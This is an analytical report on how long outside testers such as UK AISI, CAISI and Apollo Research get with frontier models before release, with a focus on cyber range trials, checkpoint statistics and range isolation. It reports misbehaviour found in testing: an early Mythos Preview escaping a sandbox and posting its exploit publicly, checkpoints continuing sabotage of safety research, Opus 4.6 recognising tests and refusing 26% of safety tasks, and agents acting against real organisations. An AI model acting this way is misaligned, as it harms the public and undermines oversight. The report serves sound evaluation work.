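OpenAI ran small range trials of its own. For o3, it built a network resembling that of a small online retailer and made 30 runs in each of several configurations. The model never reached the network's sensitive data unaided or with hints, but often succeeded when OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code. For GPT-5, OpenAI expanded the trials to five scenarios with 30 runs each, and the main version of the model solved none of them unaided.

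One of OpenAI's results also shows why the number of runs matters. Its ChatGPT agent failed all 16 runs of a simple scenario in the original tests, then succeeded in one of 30 when OpenAI retested it. If its true success rate is one in 30, there is a 58% chance that 16 runs produce no successes. Unlike outsiders waiting for access, OpenAI's staff can spread such runs over the months of training.

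The US and UK government institutes, which had already tested o1 together (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), also had early access to versions of o3 for cyber and other tests. OpenAI's system card doesn't state how long they had, so the complaint about o3 remains unchecked for the testers most likely to run a large range trial. Anthropic, by contrast, has published some government access times for its own models.

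### OpenAI in 2026

The evidence from 2026 doesn't show a lasting return to GPT-5's four weeks. SecureBio assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, according to miclchen. UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on its ranges, where it became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That result alone doesn't show how long the institute had before release.

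Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that in July 2026 some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put in place the safeguards it had promised against models that deceive or work against their developers during heavy internal use. A longer pre-release window would help with this only if it opened before the internal use began. METR now proposes separate reviews of the risks from developers' internal use of AI, and lists two rounds of risk assessment in 2026, from February to March and from August to October.

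## From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6: how long governments had

Anthropic has published the length of several government tests of its Claude models. The tests lasted between three working days and eight days, but only one of these figures is for hacking tests. In an earlier joint test, the British and American institutes examined hacking but wrote only that they had the model for a limited period.

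### The joint test in 2024

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Staff first ran practice tasks and looked for faults in the results, then corrected the prompts and software, ran the full tests and wrote up the findings. Anthropic received the initial findings before the release.

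The automated hacking tests were capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. UK AISI used 47 of them, 32 written privately and 15 from a public competition, and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The model solved 90% of the tasks at the technical non-expert level and 36% at the apprentice level, which corresponds to one to three years of professional experience. US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 competition tasks, again with ten attempts at each. The upgraded model solved 32.5% of them, while the best model in the comparison solved 35%.

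Tasks like these suit a short window. US AISI ended each attempt after 100 messages, with one command per message, and cut off any shell command after three minutes. Even if all 100 commands reached this limit, they would take only five hours, plus the model's response time. The tasks also run in containers, which are easy to copy, so many of the 400 attempts can run at the same time.

The tests showed less about whether the model could chain steps into a longer attack. It failed all eight of the harder tasks that involved planning and carrying out an attack, but UK AISI drew no strong conclusion because it hadn't designed its automated tests to cover that area thoroughly. In one network task, staff helped the model after it failed ten times on its own. It found every device on the network and drew up a correct plan, but couldn't carry it out. A range trial would have measured this ability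 more directly, though a model that struggled with apprentice-level tasks would probably not have got far in a 32-step attack.

Time affected the results in other ways. UK AISI ran the full set of tasks before it discovered that a change to its own infrastructure was making one of the agent's tools time out. Scores rose after it fixed this and a second fault, which suggested to the institute that further improvements were possible. It had tried only one design of agent software. The two institutes expected users to find better techniques after the release, and planned more extensive tests of their own. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the findings preliminary and notes that more time and resources could have broadened them.

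Fifteen months later, Cybench was too easy to be of much use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, given 30 attempts at each, the model solved every Cybench task Anthropic ran, and that it succeeded in 93% of single attempts. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer track progress in hacking with its existing tests. The card also describes network challenges, in which a model has to explore and attack several connected machines, as the closest to real operations. Testers therefore need harder and slower tests than they did in 2024, and an access window that was long enough for CTF tasks may be too short for these tests.

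### The published windows

The table lists the joint test and the windows for three later models. miclchen quotes the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic's system cards. The figures for Opus 4.6 come directly from its card and match miclchen's. A dash means these sources don't provide the information.

| Model and release date | Tester | Start | Length | Subject | Stated limits |
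|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), 22 October 2024 | UK AISI and US AISI | – | "limited period" | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Preliminary findings; limited time and resources |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 22 September | Less than a week | Alignment | Early checkpoint; short notice |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 13 November | 8 days | Alignment | – |
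| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | – | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Biology | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | Alignment | Early checkpoint; few scenarios; the model may recognise tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | One week | Biology and hacking | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research (private) | 24 January | – | Alignment | Too little evidence for a formal assessment |

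UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic released it the following Monday, which left at most five working days. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also reports that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week, but it cites Anthropic's card too, so it is not independent confirmation.

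The eight days for Opus 4.5 were probably calendar days. Testing began on Thursday 13 November, so eight working days would have lasted until the day of the release. Eight calendar days would have ended on Thursday 20 November, giving the testers six working days and leaving Anthropic one working day and a weekend before the release.

UK AISI's pre-release access windows went from less than a week to eight days and then to three working days. Three figures are too few to establish a trend, and UK AISI may have planned a smaller test for Opus 4.6.

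### What the institutes tested

All three British figures are for alignment tests, which examine whether a model pursues aims that its developer or users don't want. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* and its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 both place UK AISI's work in the alignment chapter. For Opus 4.6, the institute checked whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally. It found no sabotage, but the model refused to help with 26% of safety research tasks, down from 60% for Opus 4.5.

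UK AISI acknowledged that it had tried only a few scenarios and only one route to harm. More days could have helped with that, but would have helped less with its other concern, that a model might sabotage research only very rarely, or only when it was confident of not being caught. The institute tested an early checkpoint, but later told Anthropic that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

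The three working days UK AISI had for its alignment test therefore don't show that its cyber team was equally rushed. Anthropic writes that the British and American institutes tested Opus 4.6 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking, safeguards and misalignment. It doesn't say which institute tested which subjects, and the alignment test is the only British work for which it gives a duration. The British cyber team may have had three days, several weeks or no early access.

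The record is clearer for CAISI, which had a week with Opus 4.5 for red-teaming on biological risks, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. With Opus 4.6, it had one week for biology and one for hacking, possibly the same week. The hacking test included hundreds of challenges that the model had to solve alone, and real tasks in which it assisted security specialists. CAISI also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, which it planned to report to the software's maintainers, so a week was evidently long enough to learn something useful.

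CAISI's testing probably did not include a range trial on the scale of The Last Ones. Anthropic puts CAISI's total use at tens of millions of tokens, while UK AISI allows 100 million for a single run on that range. If CAISI used 50 million tokens on 300 challenges, each challenge received about 170,000, a fifteenth of what UK AISI allows even for the short tasks in its long-term trend. CAISI may have counted tokens differently, for instance by leaving out the history that the software resends with every command, but its total would have to be at least 20 times higher to match 20 full runs on the range.

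### Windows that nobody published

For range trials, the missing figures matter more than the published ones, because hacking tests have the fewest published dates. Outsiders cannot calculate an access window without reliable start and end dates. In the joint test of OpenAI's o1, NIST again referred to "a limited period" of access. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet report gives two release dates, 10 and 22 October, although Anthropic's version name for the model includes the later one.

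miclchen lists only models for which somebody published a length, and warns that many others had outside tests of unknown duration. The published windows could be unusually short if testers insist on disclosing them when they feel rushed. They could also be unusually long if developers prefer to publish figures that make them look generous. Charnock and colleagues conclude that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks, but they rely on public documents too.

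A developer could easily close this gap by listing each team's subject, date of first access and deadline, without revealing anything about the tests themselves. A single figure for an entire institute would not be enough, because its biology, cyber and alignment teams may start on different days and work on different checkpoints.

### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, ten days before the release. miclchen reports that Apollo had less testing time than these dates suggest. Apollo found no serious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

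Apollo judged that learning much more would require substantial further experiments that would take significant time to develop. It therefore declined to give a formal assessment. In a statement written with Anthropic, it adds that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

UK AISI published findings on the same model after three working days and stated their limits. In its scenarios, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two earlier Claude models. Different scenarios may explain why Apollo's experience differed. Opus 4.6 may also have noticed evaluations more often than it said so, since it chose correctly 80% of the time when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation.

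This problem is less serious for a range trial, because an agent that takes over a simulated network has shown it can, whether or not it recognises the simulation. Failures are harder to interpret, because the agent might have held back. Apollo's other difficulty also applies to ranges. If the first results show that a test doesn't work for a new model, a few days is not enough time to build another.

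In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that outside testers were "given only days", and wrote that even Anthropic now released a model every month or two. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 about eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after that. Mowshowitz didn't claim that Opus 4.6 was too dangerous to release, and expected he would have accepted the release after proper testing.

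Anthropic's own staff were also short of time, and they used Opus 4.6 to find faults in the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, though it considers the risk low for this model. Anthropic also left out three of the 40 Cybench tasks, partly for lack of time.

Charnock and colleagues point out that with longer access, the developer's employees have to support outside testers for longer, and the tests can interfere with the release schedule. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and agreeing on common procedures beforehand. This would save some negotiation during the access window but wouldn't shorten the runs.

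### A range trial in three or eight days

Anthropic's cards don't link UK AISI's three-day and eight-day windows to range trials, but the time formula can show whether a trial would have fitted into them. The earlier example was a trial of 20 twelve-hour runs on The Last Ones, with two days of set-up and three of review. Set-up and review alone would have taken longer than the three-day window, however many copies of the range the institute had. The eight-day window would have left three days for the runs, enough for six twelve-hour rounds, so the institute would have needed at least four copies.

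A standing range, which staff keep built, tested and ready, would make the shorter window just about feasible. Suppose access arrives on Monday morning, the findings are due on Wednesday evening, and connecting the model takes only Monday. With twenty copies, all the runs can start at six that evening and finish by six on Tuesday morning. Staff then have two days to read the transcripts and write the report, one fewer than in the example. With ten copies, the second round ends on Tuesday evening, so staff have only Wednesday for this work. With five, the last runs finish on Wednesday evening, when the findings are due.

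Even the twenty-copy schedule has almost no slack. If staff try two or three runs on Monday night and read them before launching the rest, the main batch moves to Tuesday night. A replacement checkpoint on Tuesday would have the same effect. Staff can absorb one such delay by cutting the review to a day, but they can't absorb a second.

A window of three working days is longer if it spans a weekend. Monday at 9 a.m. to Wednesday at 6 p.m. is 57 hours, but Friday at 9 a.m. to Tuesday at 6 p.m. is 105. The agents can use the extra 48 hours if somebody is on call to restart a crashed range.

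The eight-day window for Opus 4.5 would have suited a range trial much better, partly because it began on a Thursday. Staff could have spent Thursday and Friday on set-up, then run the agents from Friday evening to Monday morning. Those 63 hours are enough for five rounds, so four copies could have completed all 20 runs. Staff could then have reviewed the transcripts from Monday to Wednesday and written the final report on Thursday.

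With twenty copies, the same weekend would have allowed 60 runs, about as many as it takes to detect a 5% success rate. The main difficulty would then have been reading the messages. At the 1,750 messages per run that UK AISI recorded in its July 2026 test, 60 runs produce about 105,000.

All of these schedules need fast servers. At 2,300 tokens a second, the slow rate in the earlier example, the servers would process just under 600 million tokens in three full days and just under 1.6 billion in eight. That isn't enough for six complete runs in the shorter window or sixteen in the longer one, even with no time set aside for set-up or review.

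Elicitation would suffer most in the three-day window, which leaves at most one night for trying changes to prompts or tools. In eight days, testers could try one or two changes on the first two nights if the range was ready on arrival. A longer range would be difficult to fit into either window, because a trial of the 200-hour intrusion would take six and a half to nine days even if a standing range cut set-up to one day.

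Before these windows, AISI described a plan to run quick automated tests first and follow worrying results with more intensive tests. In a three-day window, a range trial that waited for those results would start too late. The institute would have to run the automated tests and the range trial at the same time, before knowing whether the model was capable enough to justify the longer trial.

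## Claude Mythos Preview: why the version tested matters

UK AISI has published range results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one did better on both ranges. These results are useful for judging the common proposal to deal with short access windows by giving institutes an earlier checkpoint so that they can start sooner.

### From internal use to the second result

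Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, according to the company's system card. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but restricted access to roughly 50 companies because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that UK AISI published its results six days after the announcement and was the only government body outside the US with access for testing.

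AISI later described the work as pre-deployment testing, so its access began before 7 April, and those six days don't measure how long it tested the model. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has published the date access began. If Anthropic didn't give the model to outsiders before its own staff, the pre-release window was at most 42 days.

UK AISI had probably finished its runs by the day of the announcement. The system card, dated 7 April, describes range trials by unnamed outside testers on an "early snapshot" of the model. The snapshot completed a simulated attack on a company network, which no model had done before, and failed on a range that imitates industrial equipment. Both results match UK AISI's. Anthropic estimates that the company attack would take a human over ten hours, which is consistent with UK AISI's estimate of 20 hours.

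*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), an article of 15 May, dates UK AISI's results for the newer checkpoint to Wednesday 13 May. The institute received this checkpoint after its April post, so it took at most 30 days to connect the model, make ten runs on each of two ranges, check the runs and publish the results. This is one of the few public upper limits on how long a real range trial takes. It applies to a team that already had the ranges running and had tested a close relative of the model a few weeks earlier.

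The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the partner companies also received the newer checkpoint, but gives no date. If they had it from 7 April, UK AISI's first results were out of date on the day of release. If Anthropic supplied it later, the results went out of date within about five weeks of release.

### What the two checkpoints did

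| | Earlier checkpoint (April) | Newer checkpoint (May) |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, completed runs | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, average steps | 22 of 32 | shown only as a curve |
| Cooling Tower, completed runs | none | 3 of 10 |

In Cooling Tower, the industrial range, an agent has to get through a section of ordinary office computers before it can reach the machine controllers. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in that section, so AISI warned that the failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The warning was sensible, since the next checkpoint completed the whole range.

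The choice of checkpoint also affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, level with the earlier Mythos Preview and behind the newer one. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished.

### Whether the newer checkpoint was really better

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small sets of successes and failures. The two checkpoints together completed The Last Ones in 9 of 20 runs. If the version made no difference and chance alone decided which runs succeeded, the earlier checkpoint would get three or fewer of the nine successes 18.5% of the time. A gap at least this large in either direction is twice as likely, which gives a p-value of about 0.37. That is far above the usual significance level of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant, as the overlapping confidence intervals for these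 scores suggested.

UK AISI doesn't state how many runs the earlier checkpoint had on Cooling Tower. If it had ten, the comparison is 0 of 10 against 3 of 10, and p is about 0.21. Combining the ranges, by shuffling the successes within each range separately and adding up how many each checkpoint gets, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The newer checkpoint probably was better, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the jump from three to six.

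Average steps could provide better evidence, because they also count progress in failed runs. Ten runs averaging 22 steps total 220 steps. The three completed runs account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18. The standard deviation, which measures how much the runs differ, is therefore at least 7 steps.

UK AISI shows the newer checkpoint's average only in a chart, without a number. If its four incomplete runs also averaged 18 steps, its overall average would be about 26, four more than before, and a t-test, which compares two averages, would give a p-value of about 0.2 at best. The difference would become significant if the incomplete runs averaged about 22 steps, which would raise the overall average to 28. The published step data therefore aren't enough to settle the question either. The chart's shaded band shows only the range from the worst run to the best, which is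 not enough to calculate the standard deviation. A two-line list of the final step reached in each run would be enough.

A higher score could have causes other than a better checkpoint. UK AISI's staff had more experience with the model by the second trial, and better prompts or tools would also raise the score. The institute doesn't state whether it kept its prompts and tools the same.

### The case for earlier checkpoints

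Earlier access moves much of the preparation out of the final window. Staff can connect the model, find faults in the range and choose their prompts on a version that won't be released, then reuse the set-up. In the example of 20 runs on 20 copies of The Last Ones, set-up takes two of the five and a half days. If connecting the final version takes only half a day, the trial takes four days. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives some support for this, since much of the early testing served as preparation.

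If an early checkpoint completes a range, the final version very likely can too, because further training usually adds skill. The institute can then warn the developer weeks before release. An early failure is much weaker evidence about the final version, as Cooling Tower showed.

Anthropic writes that it generally evaluates several snapshots of a model and considers both the release candidates and the trend during training. It also adjusted Mythos Preview's training several times after early versions took reckless actions in internal use.

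Outside testers examined two unreleased checkpoints of Mythos Preview for alignment. They started the model partway through a task in which an AI system was already sabotaging safety research, and checked whether it would continue. The earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%. Anthropic doesn't name the testers, but the AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes the same test and reports the same 7%. So the Institute's alignment team apparently tested one checkpoint and then another before release.

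### The case against them

The main objection comes from UK AISI, which wrote in its May post that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A reader of the April results would have concluded that no model could complete Cooling Tower, but a month later one had. Testing only an earlier checkpoint can also overstate risk, since the rate of continued sabotage fell from 12% in the earlier checkpoint to 7% in the released model.

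Testers can't easily predict the size of such changes. The New York Times reports that UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained. They may not know whether a model was trained between two checkpoints to answer more politely or to practise hacking for thousands of hours. Developers could help by telling testers what kind of training remains, without revealing the details.

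Early checkpoints can also be riskier to test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a closed environment and contact the researcher. The model succeeded, then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several public websites. Anthropic writes that all the most severe incidents involved earlier versions, from before some of its most effective training against such behaviour. An institute that runs hacking tests on an early checkpoint therefore needs especially secure ranges.

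A developer might also offer an early checkpoint in place of the final one. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than two previous Claude models. Anthropic expected the final version to behave somewhat better, but wrote that it regretted being unable to give Andon Labs access to check.

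Access to an early checkpoint does not guarantee enough time for testing either. Outsiders who tested an early snapshot of Mythos Preview on AI research tasks were "severely time constrained", because the tasks take many hours to run. The model found four of the five main insights in an unpublished research problem, and the testers think it missed the fifth partly because of the lack of time. They could run only a limited number of experiments, so they treated the results as a lower bound.

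Pre-release testing depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic didn't give UK AISI a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release on 1 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

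### A full trial first and a short one at the end

Most of the objections are to relying on the early checkpoint alone. An institute could instead run a full trial on an early checkpoint and a short trial on the final one to confirm the results.

The full trial might consist of 40 runs on each range. At 100 million tokens per run, one range needs 4 billion tokens, which would take 20 days at the slow rate of 2,300 tokens a second used in the earlier examples. That is acceptable if the checkpoint arrives early enough. Mythos Preview was announced six weeks after its first internal use. Staff can read transcripts as they come in, repair whatever is broken and write most of the report. They then keep the prompts, tools and token budget unchanged, because any change would make the two trials hard to compare. If they later find a much better prompt, they need to repeat some runs on the early checkpoint,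 so the developer should keep it available.

The confirming trial has to be quick. With ten copies of the range, ten 12-hour runs finish overnight. If connecting the final version takes one day and reviewing half as many transcripts as in the 20-run example takes a day and a half, the whole trial takes three days. The developer's servers would have to supply about 23,000 tokens a second during the runs. At the slow rate, the runs alone would take five days, so a developer with little spare capacity should save it for the confirming trial and let the full trial run slowly.

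Ten runs can detect some changes much better than others. The table shows how many completions the final version needs to differ significantly from the early checkpoint under Fisher's exact test. The last column gives the true success rate at which the confirming trial would reach that number 80% of the time.

| Early checkpoint | Runs on final version | Completions needed | True rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
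| 12 of 40 | 10 | 7 | about 76% |
| 12 of 40 | 20 | 12 | about 66% |
| 0 of 40 | 10 | 2 | about 27% |
| 0 of 40 | 20 | 3 | about 20% |

If the early checkpoint completes a range 30% of the time, the short trial reliably detects only a very large improvement. With a rise to a true rate of 60%, like the one UK AISI's scores suggest for The Last Ones, only 38% of ten-run trials would produce the seven or more completions needed to detect it. Doubling the number of runs raises the chance of detection to 60%. A small full trial also makes detection harder. If the early checkpoint has only ten runs and completes three, the final version needs to complete nine out of ten for the trials to detect an improvement.

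Counting steps helps only a little. If the standard deviation is 7 steps, the lowest value that fits the April results, comparing 40 early runs with ten final ones can reliably detect a difference of about 7 steps, which means the average would have to rise from 22 to 29. Steps are more useful on a range that neither version completes, because there they are the only sign of progress.

The short trial is much better at finding a new ability. If the early checkpoint never completes Cooling Tower and the final version has a true success rate of 30%, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one completion and an 85% chance of producing the two needed for significance. A single completion shows that the model can complete the range, provided that someone has read the transcript and ruled out a shortcut. The institute should report it without waiting for a significant difference.

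The confirming runs should therefore go mainly to ranges that the early checkpoint failed. If the early checkpoint has already completed The Last Ones 12 times, the developer knows the model can carry out such an attack. A somewhat higher success rate is unlikely to change the decision about release, but a first completion of Cooling Tower might. This only works while the institute has a range that the early checkpoint can't finish, and after May 2026, UK AISI no longer had one for the newest version of Mythos Preview.

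## The UK institute's permanent ranges: what can be prepared before a model arrives

UK AISI was able to test Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack only because it already had the range, including its network, when the model arrived. It used the range again a month later to test the newer checkpoint. A short access window limits a trial less when an institute prepares more of it in advance, but some of the work can't start until the model arrives.

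### From short tasks to ranges

When UK AISI designed its first tests in 2023, AI evaluations mostly consisted of written questions with graded answers. Ghanem said in his 2025 talk that the institute went straight to automated CTF tasks to make the most of its short access windows. It commissioned its own tasks before adapting public ones, reasoning that it knew better than contest organisers which risks it wanted to measure.

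All-or-nothing scoring made progress hard to measure. Ghanem described two remedies. One is to divide a task into milestones. The other is to use automatic graders to summarise where agents got stuck, which helps most with hundreds or thousands of runs. These remedies give partial credit, but they can't make a flat network of containers require exploration and backtracking.

The institute looked at existing ranges and found none that quite met its needs. Some dated from the early 2020s and suited the AI systems of that time. Others were for training people and usually demonstrated one weakness at a time, with little to mislead the player. Software that generates ranges automatically can combine weaknesses in many ways, but it struggles to produce a network in which a document on one machine explains something about another.

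Ghanem suspected that few good ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. If he is right, an institute would struggle to find people with the necessary skills even if it had plenty of time to build a range.

### How the institute builds a range

Staff first create the range's virtual machines on the hypervisor on the institute's physical servers. Each machine has its own operating system, so one range can include both a Windows office computer and a Linux server. Ghanem said the institute had considered extending Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, with add-ons that imitate firewalls, but this would not have removed the other drawbacks of containers. Virtual machines also make it reasonably safe for staff to install outdated software with known security holes.

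Staff then connect the machines and set up the firewalls that determine which ones can reach each other. They have to plan the clues for the network as a whole, because a password found on one machine is useful only if it opens something elsewhere. Monitoring tools record whether the agent would have set off an alarm. Defenders can also use the logs to see what an intrusion by an AI agent looks like. Finally, the range needs a way to check that the attack had its intended effect.

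UK AISI has published some of its software for this work. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* describes a package that defines each test in two configuration files, one for the test itself and one for the machines it needs. Researchers can then vary the prompt or the agent's tools without rewriting the set-up code. The institute had used the package for several months on tests ranging from CTF tasks to simulated national infrastructure, and called it "remarkably straightforward", though it was judging its own product. Someone still has to design the attack and make sure it works.

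### Which work can be done early

| Work | Before the model arrives | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Build, test and copy it | Restart crashed copies |
| Difficulty | Time human experts or score each step | – |
| Comparison | Run released models | Run the new model |
| Agent software | Test tools on released models | Connect the model; choose prompts and settings |
| Scoring | Write and test automatic checks | Read transcripts |
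| Isolation | Full check | Short check of the final set-up |

Timing human experts takes so long that it has to be done before a model arrives. If five experts each spent 20 hours on The Last Ones, that would take 100 hours of expert time, or twelve and a half working days. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and estimates the times for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks.

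Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a cheaper method. The people who design a scenario score the difficulty of each step once, before any AI system attempts it, and colleagues review the scores. They rate five skills separately: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, reconnaissance, staying hidden and deceiving people. With the ratings written as c₁ to c₅, the score of a step is

ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

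A step's score depends mostly on the hardest skill it requires. For example, a step rated 3.0 for writing exploits and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2, whereas adding the ratings would give 4.9. The designers rate planning once for the whole scenario, and this rating adds at most about two points to the total.

Irregular applied the method to a ten-step attack modelled on those of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step, with a score of 3.4, was using stolen credentials to reach a second machine. If an agent got stuck there, testers would immediately have a plausible explanation. However, the scores measure difficulty for people, and AI agents sometimes fail at things people do quickly.

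Runs with released models provide a baseline and test the range. UK AISI has run The Last Ones with open-weight models, which anyone can download, so this work needs no pre-release access. In July 2026, AISI compared a new range with an existing one by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. Calibration on this scale, about six times the number of runs in the 20-run example, would be hard to fit into a window of a few days.

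Released models can test only the part of a range they reach, so a person or script has to carry out the whole attack beforehand. *Inspect Cyber* supports such checks, and AISI is adding more to make sure agents can solve its tasks by the intended route.

### Which work has to wait

Elicitation needs the new model because a prompt that works well for one model may not suit another. Ghanem also described testing in which an expert gives the model a hard task, then hints until it succeeds. The amount of help it needs gives a rough idea of how close it is to succeeding alone. In a more open-ended version, the expert plays an unsophisticated attacker and asks the model how to achieve some goal. Ghanem recommended always leaving time for this, since an expert may think of something the fixed tests don't cover.

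Even with thorough preparation, review takes three of the roughly four days in the earlier example of 20 runs on 20 copies of The Last Ones. Staff can practise the review on transcripts from released models and correct their automatic graders in advance. That should speed up the search for crashed machines and familiar shortcuts, but a new model may find a shortcut that the graders have not been tested on.

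### Models outgrow the ranges

Ghanem gave his talk in February 2025, and by May 2026 the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed both of UK AISI's ranges. Evaluators can still use a completed range to measure how often a model succeeds and how many tokens it needs, but once the best models complete it in nearly every run, it no longer distinguishes between them.

A range that takes a human 200 hours, ten times as long as The Last Ones, might last roughly 16 months. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, and AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its November 2025 estimate of eight months per doubling would give 27 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than either trend predicted, so even 16 months may be optimistic.

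The trend is also based on short tasks at a low token budget. A longer range isn't necessarily harder, but it always takes longer to run, so designers can't just keep adding steps.

Active defences can make a range harder without making it longer, but defended ranges need more preparation than the ones they replace. UK AISI said in May 2026 that it was developing new ranges, improving the existing ones and adding active defences. A defender might disconnect the agent after a certain number of alarms. If that number is too low, no model gets past the first scan of the network, and if it is too high, the defender makes no difference. Staff have to find the right number by running released models on the range, and the new scores can't be compared with those from the undefended version.

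### Checking the isolation

A range for hacking tests has to prevent the agent from reaching anything outside it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes between limiting the agent's tools, protecting the computer that hosts the test and controlling network access. The software that controls the agent runs outside the isolated environment and sends the agent's commands into it. For high-risk tests, the toolkit includes a plugin for Proxmox, a hypervisor.

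Staff need to recheck the isolation for each trial, because barriers that contained one model may not contain one that is better at hacking. In July 2026, agents in UK AISI's cyber testing took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations over the internet. The institute is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and finer network controls, to its ranges.

A thorough check can take longer than many pre-release windows. AISI staff spent two weeks using AI models to search a copy of the institute's research platform for configuration errors. They found several, including one that would have let attackers impersonate other users. The exercise covered the wider platform rather than a range, but it suggests that the main inspection should happen before access begins. Staff can then limit the final check to what has changed, such as a new tool or an extra network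 connection.

Tighter controls also create new work. UK AISI used to allow internet access partly so that agents could download tools. If it closes that connection, staff have to store the tools on the range beforehand. They may miss one that the new model would have chosen, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

An agent can also learn things from its environment that testers would prefer to hide. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred who was operating it. Clues that it is running at a testing institute may change how an agent behaves, so staff should look for them when they inspect the range.

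### Stopping a test early

Testers can also save time by running fewer repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool called optstop, which determines during a test whether more repeats are worthwhile. The institute developed it because tests were becoming longer and more expensive while faster releases left less time to run them.

optstop estimates the model's success rate and a credible interval, a span of values that should contain the true rate with a given probability, by default 97%. It can stop under either of two rules. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, expresses the precision rule as

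upper end of the interval − lower end < δ

where δ is a target that the tester sets. In his tests it was 0.05, or five percentage points. The stabilisation rule applies when the interval has practically stopped shrinking, so that more repeats would add cost but little precision. If neither rule applies, the test continues to its planned end. optstop applies the rules both to individual tasks and to groups of tasks, so it can stop repeating an easy task while the harder ones continue.

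Early stopping is riskiest when successes are rare, because the next run might have been the first success. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times as wide as it is and makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, each repeated ten times, for roughly 2,000 planned runs. He completed all of them and then calculated where optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs, and the average score would have changed by 0.6 percentage points.

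These results are weak evidence about a range trial. The tasks came from public benchmarks such as MATH (mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and WritingBench. Even in the pass-or-fail settings, where optstop saved 59% to 84%, it needed more than 300 runs each time. Pilditch acknowledges that smaller designs save less.

If a model completes a range 30% of the time, it takes about 1,600 runs to get a 97% interval that is five percentage points wide. After ten runs, the interval is more than 50 points wide, so the precision rule would not stop the trial. The stabilisation rule needs at least four estimates of how fast the interval is shrinking, and each estimate draws on several earlier updates, so the rule has little chance to apply within ten runs.

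UK AISI argues that cutting even a few long runs can save a lot. It can save many tokens if the runs happen one after another. But if ten runs start together on ten copies of the range, there is no later run to cancel, and the trial takes just as long.

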